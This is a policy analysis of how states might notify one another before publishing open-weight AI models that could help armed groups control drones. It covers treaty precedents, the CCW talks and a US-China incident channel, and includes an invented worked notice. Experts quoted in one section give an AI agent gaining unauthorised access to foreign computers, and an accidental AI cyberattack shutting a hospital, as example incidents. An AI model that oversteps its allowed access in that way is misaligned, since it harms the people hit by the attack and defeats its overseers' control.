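Twenty-four hours' notice is enough for a missile test, since the recipient only has to avoid mistaking it for an attack. India and Pakistan give each other more, at least 72 hours before a five-day launch window opens. Recipients of a notice about an AI model need time to read it, ask questions and perhaps request another test, so the sixty days in the earlier example seem reasonable.

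Sixty days' notice would still be too short for most physical defences, which take much longer to buy and deliver. A notice that defenders could act on would have to come when training begins, before anyone knows what the model can do.

Releases are also sometimes delayed, so a notice could stay valid for thirty days after the planned release date. Under the 1988 agreement, a notice stays valid for four days, and neither side has to report a cancellation, or a delay within that period. Further training that improved the model's results would require a new notice, but correcting a spelling mistake in its documentation would not.

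An annual declaration takes less work but gives no warning of a particular release. Parties to the Biological Weapons Convention are supposed to declare their research centres, biodefence programmes, unusual outbreaks and vaccine factories every year. For most of the declarations' history, fewer than half of the parties submitted one in a given year, and in the early 2020s only slightly more than half did. Puscas calls the submissions "rather scant and inconsistent" and attributes this more to unwillingness than to a lack of staff. Science has also advanced faster than the forms have been updated, which would be a greater problem for AI.

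### What the recipient may do

The Cartagena Protocol gives recipients the most power. Before the first shipment of a living modified organism, such as seed for planting, the exporter or its government notifies the importing state. That state has 90 days to acknowledge the notice and 270 days to decide, and its silence does not count as consent. The procedure has limited reach because several of the largest exporters of modified crops, including the United States, Canada and Argentina, never joined.

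Consent works when a shipment has one destination. A published model reaches every country at once, so every participant would have a veto. If each of 100 states refused only 2% of models, and they decided independently, the chance that all of them would approve a given model would be

0.98^100 ≈ 13%.

Some refusals would have nothing to do with safety, since a government could block a foreign competitor's model to help its own companies.

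A right to ask questions and receive an answer within a fixed time, perhaps fourteen days, is more realistic. The sending state could still delay or forbid the release under its own law, and a worried recipient could urge it to do so. Recipients could also ignore the notice. A communication channel only helps if governments are willing to use it. Shoker and colleagues recall that in February 2023, after a Chinese balloon crossed the United States, the Chinese military refused a hotline call from the American defence secretary.

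### A worked notice

In this invented example, a company in State A is about to publish the robot-control model. State A's authority uses four questions modelled on the health regulations, and two answers of yes require a notice:

1. Does the model beat the best published tool by at least 10 percentage points on a harmless proxy task?
2. Does it raise an armed group's chance of completing a whole mission enough to reach level 3 of the illustrative ladder?
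3. Can it run without data-centre hardware?
4. Did its training include military data that others cannot readily obtain?

The company gives the model fifty demonstrations on a simulated drone and then has it follow a van through unfamiliar streets. The model succeeds in 124 of 200 attempts (62%), and the best published tool, after the same preparation, succeeds in 90 (45%). The difference is 17 points, with a plausible range of about 7 to 27, so on the best estimate the answer to the first question is yes. Nobody knows the answer to the second, because a proper trial might need more than a thousand people. The third answer is yes, because the model runs on a gaming graphics card. The fourth is no, but two yes answers are enough.

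The same questions give sensible results for the other test cases. For the small detector, only the hardware question gets a yes, so its developers can publish it without a notice. The military derivative triggers a notice if it is small and its makers trained it on scarce footage. The general model needs a server, so unless its training data included such footage, it triggers a notice only if the answers to the first two questions are both yes.

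State A then sends the full version of the notice.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Sender and date | AI authority of State A, 1 March 2027 |
| Developer | Name and address of the company |
| Model | Robot control, 7 billion parameters; turns camera images and instructions into movements |
| Intended use | Warehouse robots and delivery drones |
| Planned release | Weights and adaptation software, between 30 April and 30 May 2027 |
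| Reason for notice | Yes to questions 1 and 3; no to 4; question 2 not tested |
| Result | 60–70% success at following a vehicle in simulation, 10–20 points above the best published tool |
| Effort in testing | Fifty demonstrations, one week on eight processors |
| File check | Hash of the weights |
| Withheld | Weights, training data and adaptation method |
| Contact | Duty officer at the authority |

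On 10 March, State B asks whether the model also works at night and whether it can follow a person. The company tests both. Twelve days later, State A replies that the model's success rate falls to about 30% in the dark and that it follows a person nearly as well as it follows a van. State B finds the second answer more worrying than anything in the original notice.

State C asks for the weights. State A refuses but offers to run State C's test scenes on its own computers. State C sends twenty scenes with trees and decoy vehicles, even though doing so reveals something about what its army finds difficult. The model does poorly on the decoys.

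In mid-April, State A asks the company to hold back the software that adapts the model to aircraft. The company agrees, because its warehouse customers do not need it, and publishes only the weights on 30 April. A skilled team can write a replacement in a few weeks, but a less skilled one may give up.

On 2 May, State B downloads the model, confirms the hash and repeats the test with 500 demonstrations instead of 50. The model now succeeds 78% of the time. State A had disclosed how much effort went into its test, so it did not lie, but its notice understated what a determined user could achieve. The two authorities agree to use 500 demonstrations in future, though they can do nothing about the copies already downloaded.

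The waiting period has produced better information and one modest change to the release. It would have produced less if a foreign company outside the arrangement had published a similar model in early April.

### How many notices there would be

The hosting site Hugging Face passed one million public models in September 2024 and two million about a year later, so people were uploading roughly a million a year. Most uploads are not new models but derivatives: fine-tuned, compressed or converted versions of existing ones. Suppose that 2% of uploads are new models and that one in a thousand of those triggers a notice:

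1,000,000 × 0.02 × 0.001 = 20 notices a year

Both shares are guesses. If one new model in a hundred triggered a notice, there would be 200 a year, which a small office could still handle.

Requiring notices for derivatives would greatly increase the total. A compressed copy of a notified model usually has nearly the same abilities, so its notice would contain the same answers to the four questions. If each of the 20 models had 500 derivatives, there would be 10,000 more notices. At two days each, reading them all would take about 100 officials a year in every country that did so. The estimate of 500 is too low for the most popular models. Alibaba said in 2025 that developers had built more than 100,000 models on its Qwen family.

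Exempting derivatives would avoid an unmanageable number of notices but miss military derivatives, which may matter most. A separate rule could let the original notice cover a derivative unless it adds scarce military data, beats the notified model by 10 points on a proxy task, or lets a model that needed a server run on hardware a drone can carry. If 1% of the 10,000 derivatives did so, there would be 100 extra notices.

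Notification would also have to cover derivatives of models that never triggered a notice. Otherwise, a detector retrained on battlefield footage would be exempt. There might be about 970,000 of these derivatives a year, far too many to test individually. But hosting sites could ask everyone who uploads a model whether they trained it on military data, and only those who said yes would have to answer the four questions. If one in 50,000 derivatives triggered a notice, that would add about 20 notices a year, for a total of around 140.

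People who wanted to avoid attention would answer no, and the country hosting the files would probably be the first to give notice of their model.

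## Where states could agree on notification

A notice like State A's is useful only if other governments have agreed to read it and to send their own. No existing forum appears to have a mandate covering the publication of civilian AI models. The CCW is the obvious candidate by subject, because its parties are already working on autonomous weapons. The United States and China have agreed on a channel for warning each other about AI incidents, which is closer in form to a notification system.

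### How the CCW decides

The CCW's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. The threat of an objection often persuades the others to weaken its wording.

At the previous review conference, in 2021, most parties wanted to open negotiations on binding rules. Russia, the United States, India and Israel were mainly responsible for preventing this, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021), and the conference agreed only to ten days of discussion in 2022. Governments can also object to procedure. In November 2024 Russia would confirm the rules for the annual meeting only if the other parties restricted observers, so the parties met informally, as Varella reports in *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* (2024).

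Both problems returned at the Seventh Review Conference in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026. Some formal meetings were cancelled because Russia objected to the rules of procedure, according to HeadTopics' *UN states agree to develop rules on lethal autonomous weapons*. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. Khaama Press reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this.

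The parties compromised by agreeing to "develop" an instrument after some delegations refused to accept "negotiate", as the conference's president explained in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The new mandate goes further than the experts' previous one, which was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025), but it doesn't commit anyone to a treaty. The experts now have two years to develop the instrument and recommend whether it should be a binding protocol, according to Anews.

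### What the parties want from the next two years

The United States and Russia both argue that existing law is enough, Reuters reported in March in an article carried by ThePrint. But they want different things from the expert group. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention* records their positions at the September preparatory meeting. Russia's delegate saw no convincing case for new restrictions and wanted the group to remain a forum for discussion, while the American delegate asked for more sessions, with subgroups on legal and technical questions. The United States also proposed, as a confidence-building measure, that states voluntarily tell one another how they apply the law of war to autonomous weapons.

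India similarly wanted governments to compare how they carry out the agreed elements at home. These proposals offer the best chance of agreement on notification in the CCW, because two major military powers already accept some exchange of information. Both proposals concern what states do with their own weapons, so extending them to a company's planned release would be a large step.

Supporters of a treaty were impatient. Austria's delegate said that another mandate for discussion would not settle the open questions. Switzerland wanted a binding instrument but would accept one that combined legal duties with political commitments. That mix might suit notification fairly well, since states could ban certain weapons in the binding part and promise to give notice in the voluntary part.

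The International Committee of the Red Cross had urged states to negotiate a binding instrument in 2027. It also wanted a ban on autonomous weapons that target people directly (ICRC, 2026). After the conference, it expressed regret at the outcome and pointed to an October vote in the First Committee, the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee, in which 163 states had called for negotiations on an instrument. A minority cannot block a resolution there, but a resolution does not bind the states that vote for it and could not force the CCW to change its mandate.

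### Transfers and armed groups in the CCW texts

The parties endorsed eleven guiding principles in 2019. Under one of them, a state that develops or acquires a new autonomous weapon should consider the risks that terrorists will acquire it and that it will spread. Another is that CCW measures should not hamper peaceful uses of autonomous technology. Neither principle calls for any action by a company that publishes a civilian robot-control model, and the company could cite the second in its defence.

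A December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), went further and would have required states to refrain from manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully. In the draft of 3 September 2026, the chair removed a paragraph, probably this one, that Austria's delegate described as covering manufacturing. The chair said some delegations would not accept "shall" because it sounded like treaty language, while "should" might weaken obligations that states already have. He left the matter for possible future negotiations.

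According to the United Nations transcript, Armenia's delegate would have welcomed language in the revised draft on the transfer of military technology with autonomous functions and its diversion to unintended users. Diversion is the part of arms control closest to the worry that armed groups could use open models, because it concerns what happens after an item leaves its first owner.

Restoring the December paragraph would not bring any of the four test cases under the CCW. It covered only complete weapons that nobody could use lawfully. The military derivative is a component that an army could fit to a drone that complies with the law of war. To cover releases, the parties would have to add a commitment about components, or at least a voluntary exchange about models that developers on their territory plan to publish. Either Türkiye, which has a reservation about source code and training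 data, or India, which warned against impeding legitimate research, could block the addition.

A majority of the parties could try to go around such objections. At the September meeting, Panama's delegate mentioned Article 8 of the convention, which lets a majority of at least 18 parties call a conference to consider a new protocol. The conference would probably still try to adopt the protocol by consensus. Supporters could also write their own treaty outside the CCW, as other governments did to ban antipersonnel landmines and cluster munitions. Russia could not veto a notification duty in that treaty, but the United States and China, whose companies publish most of the leading open-weight models, would probably not join. South Africa, which wants negotiations, warned against moving the subject out of the CCW.

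### The American and Chinese incident channel

The United States and China have approached the subject through AI policy. After the May 2026 summit in Beijing, they signalled interest in working together on AI "guardrails" and agreed to further talks. Neither government confirmed reports that autonomous weapons and the misuse of open-source tools had been on the agenda.

In September, before Xi's visit to Washington, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York, and American officials proposed a dialogue through which each country would notify the other of AI incidents that affected national security. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) compares the two governments' accounts of the summit that followed. The US government announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI, and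 a separate channel for incidents. The Chinese government spoke of exchanging views on risks and benefits, preventing misuse and keeping AI under human control.

Lonergan considers both arrangements confidence-building measures rather than arms control, since they restrain neither country and include no verification or enforcement. This may make states more likely to agree to them, because a government that dislikes arms control can still find a phone contact useful.

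The governments planned the next round for November. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said that Trump and Xi's meeting in Shenzhen the following week would advance the dialogue. He also expected the two sides to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). That would be a useful step towards notification, because a test result is hard to interpret without knowing how the test was done. China's public summary of the agreement did not list pre-release testing (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

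By 17 November the governments had not announced a separate date for the round. They also had not said who would staff the channel, what would count as an incident or how the recipient of a warning should respond. It is unclear whether the round took place or produced anything, so there is no good evidence yet that the channel works.

### Warning after an incident, notice before a release

Even a working incident channel would serve a different purpose from the notice in the worked example. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely trigger for using the channel was an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in the other country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, gave VOA the example of an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

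In both examples something has already gone wrong, and the warning is meant partly to stop the other side from mistaking an accident for an attack. It has to arrive within hours and can be short. When a state is notified before a model's release, nothing has happened yet, and it has weeks to ask questions. It needs to know what the model can do, which is more sensitive information than an accident warning contains.

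Incident warnings suit closed models better than open ones. Bessent described a channel for each government to report serious incidents involving its own models. If a closed model breaks into a hospital's network, its developer has logs that may show what happened. But suppose an armed group in a third country puts a Chinese open-weight model on its drones and attacks a port. The developer has no logs, and Beijing may learn of the attack from the news. It could then tell Washington little except that the model is public. With notice before publication, Washington could have known how well the model tracks moving objects, though not that the attack would happen.

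Incident reports and release notices could share a channel and staff. Triolo said that each government would first need a domestic rule requiring major companies to report serious incidents, and that the two governments would then have to agree on when to notify each other. He suggested that technical staff in existing AI safety institutions could run the system. Release notices would need the same preparation, but their threshold would be harder to agree on, because it is easier to agree that a hospital has lost its computers than that a model flies a drone 10 points better than the best published tool.

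Neither country is ready to send such notices reliably. The American voluntary review reportedly leaves out open-weight models, and China's filing rules apply to public services rather than published weights. If the channel accepted release notices, officials on both sides would have to rely on their companies to volunteer the information.

### Open-weight models as a subject for cooperation

Researchers Kristy Loke and Stephen Casper argue in The Wire China that open-weight models are an unusually promising subject for agreement between the United States and China, mainly because anyone can inspect a published model. An American laboratory can test a Chinese model on its own computers without trusting the developer or sending inspectors, which is impossible with a closed model.

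Loke and Casper also see common interests between the United States and China. Both governments promote open models as a source of growth, and a serious accident could turn the public in either country against the models. Both have begun to look at the risks. China's internet regulator has urged developers of open models to assess security flaws more thoroughly, and a government-linked think tank has evaluated 15 leading open coding models for misuse and other risks. In the United States, CAISI has tested DeepSeek's models. Loke and Casper would start with a technical working group that meets regularly and takes advice from developers. The group might later write shared standards for high-risk open models and agree on capabilities that neither country should release.

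The argument about inspection is strong, but inspection works only after publication, like the file check in the worked notice. The argument about common interests fits its own examples of misuse, biology and cyberattacks, better than it fits drones. Neither government wants an amateur to make a virus, but each wants its own army to have better autonomous weapons than the other's.

On drones, the two countries probably share an interest only in keeping the capability from armed groups. A military derivative that let a small group direct twenty drones could threaten ports, airports and politicians in both countries. Talks might get further if they began with that danger and left aside how much a model helps a major army. Even then, Loke and Casper accept that either side might be tempted to use safety standards against the other, for example by declaring a competitor's model dangerous to protect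 its own companies. According to VOA, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said in a Council on Foreign Relations panel discussion that September's limited results may already be close to the most the relationship allows.

### Other forums

| Forum | Members | How it decides | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCW | 128 states, including the United States, China and Russia | Consensus | Autonomous weapons; an instrument to develop over two years |
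| US–China dialogue and channel | Two governments | Both must agree | Risks and benefits of advanced AI; warnings of incidents |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | 42 states, including the United States and Russia but not China | Consensus | Exports of arms and dual-use goods |
| Political Declaration on military AI | 58 states by November 2024, not including China or Russia | Each state decides whether to endorse it | States' own military use of AI |
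| UN General Assembly | All 193 UN members | Votes; resolutions on these subjects do not bind states | Includes military AI and autonomous weapons |
| Network of AI safety institutes | Founded by nine countries and the EU, without China | Voluntary cooperation | Methods for testing models |

Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement already notify one another of certain arms exports and refused licences. They could add models trained to find military targets to the arrangement's control lists. They would also have to change the rule that exempts software in the public domain from dual-use controls, because it would exempt any published model. Russia could block either change, and China would not have to follow it. The United States and several allies have coordinated controls on quantum computers and chipmaking tools outside the arrangement and could do the same for models, although customs officers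 cannot stop a download as they can a shipment of equipment.

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023. Governments that endorse it make voluntary promises about their own armed forces, including to test military AI, review its legality and train the people who use it. Endorsing states could also promise, without a treaty, to tell one another about civilian releases above a threshold. This might be the quickest text to write. But China has not endorsed the declaration, so notices would not cover the developers of many of the strongest open models.

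The UN General Assembly can act over the objections of a few powerful states. In December 2024 it asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views on military AI, focusing on uses other than autonomous weapons, which it left largely to separate discussions. A future resolution would have to cover both subjects and invite states to give notice of relevant releases. The United States could ignore it. Dawn's *China’s Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit* reports that the United States has rejected efforts to regulate AI in international bodies. China has instead proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation, which Chinese officials have said could be based in Shanghai. That organisation might accept a notification role, but American participation seems unlikely.

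The **network of AI safety institutes**, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024, is the only one of these forums that consists mainly of people who test models. Its members have run joint tests to learn why their results differ. They could do the same for drone evaluations that simulate floods and moving vans, so that a score of 62% meant the same thing in London and Tokyo. The institutes could then write the test that a notification agreement refers to, though they cannot make that agreement on behalf of their foreign ministries. To handle notices, the network would need rules for protecting information about unreleased models, a link to a Chinese testing body and permission from governments to share what it learned.

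### A narrow agreement or a universal one

A narrow agreement would include the countries whose companies publish the leading open models: the United States, China and perhaps France, where Mistral is based. Two or three governments can settle a list of questions faster than 128 can, and they can correct the list when a test proves too easy. The agreement would also cover most large new releases from the start.

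Derivatives are harder to cover because anyone can make them anywhere. They accounted for about 120 of the roughly 140 notices a year in the earlier estimate, and new models for only about 20. A narrow agreement could still cover many derivatives if the country that hosts the files also had a duty to notify. Hugging Face is an American company, and one of the main Chinese equivalents, ModelScope, belongs to Alibaba. A detector retrained in Brazil and uploaded to Hugging Face would then come under the agreement even though Brazil had not joined. The agreement would not cover the same files if a group put them on its own server in another country outside the agreement.

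A universal agreement would give notice to the states that may need it most. A small country facing an armed group with drones has a strong interest in knowing about a new robot-control model and may have no laboratory that could discover the danger itself. Developers also could not avoid the rules by moving to another country. But many members would have no authority able to collect developers' notices, and half the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention have struggled to send an annual form. Notifying every government is also close to making a public announcement, which would discourage senders from including test results.

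A universal agreement also takes longer, and open models improve in the meantime. Parties to the CCW have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014, and their new mandate runs until 2028 without a promise of binding rules. If the gap between closed and open models stays at a few months, several generations of open models will appear before then.

It would therefore make sense to begin with the main publishers and let others join. In the first year, the United States and China could use the incident channel to share only the kind of model and the planned release date, for releases that their developers report voluntarily. They could send the same notices to any state that asked. They would add test results once testers from both countries had tried the same tasks on a model that was already public, a trial that would not reveal either side's secrets.

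The two governments could suspend a bilateral arrangement whenever relations worsened. Triolo thinks the incident channel could remain useful in tense periods if both sides protect sensitive information well, but release notices may be more fragile, because each one helps the recipient follow its competitor's progress. Adding members would make the exchange less dependent on one relationship. Brazil and India might reasonably refuse to adopt a test they had no part in writing, so the founders would do well to invite engineers from both countries to the first trials.
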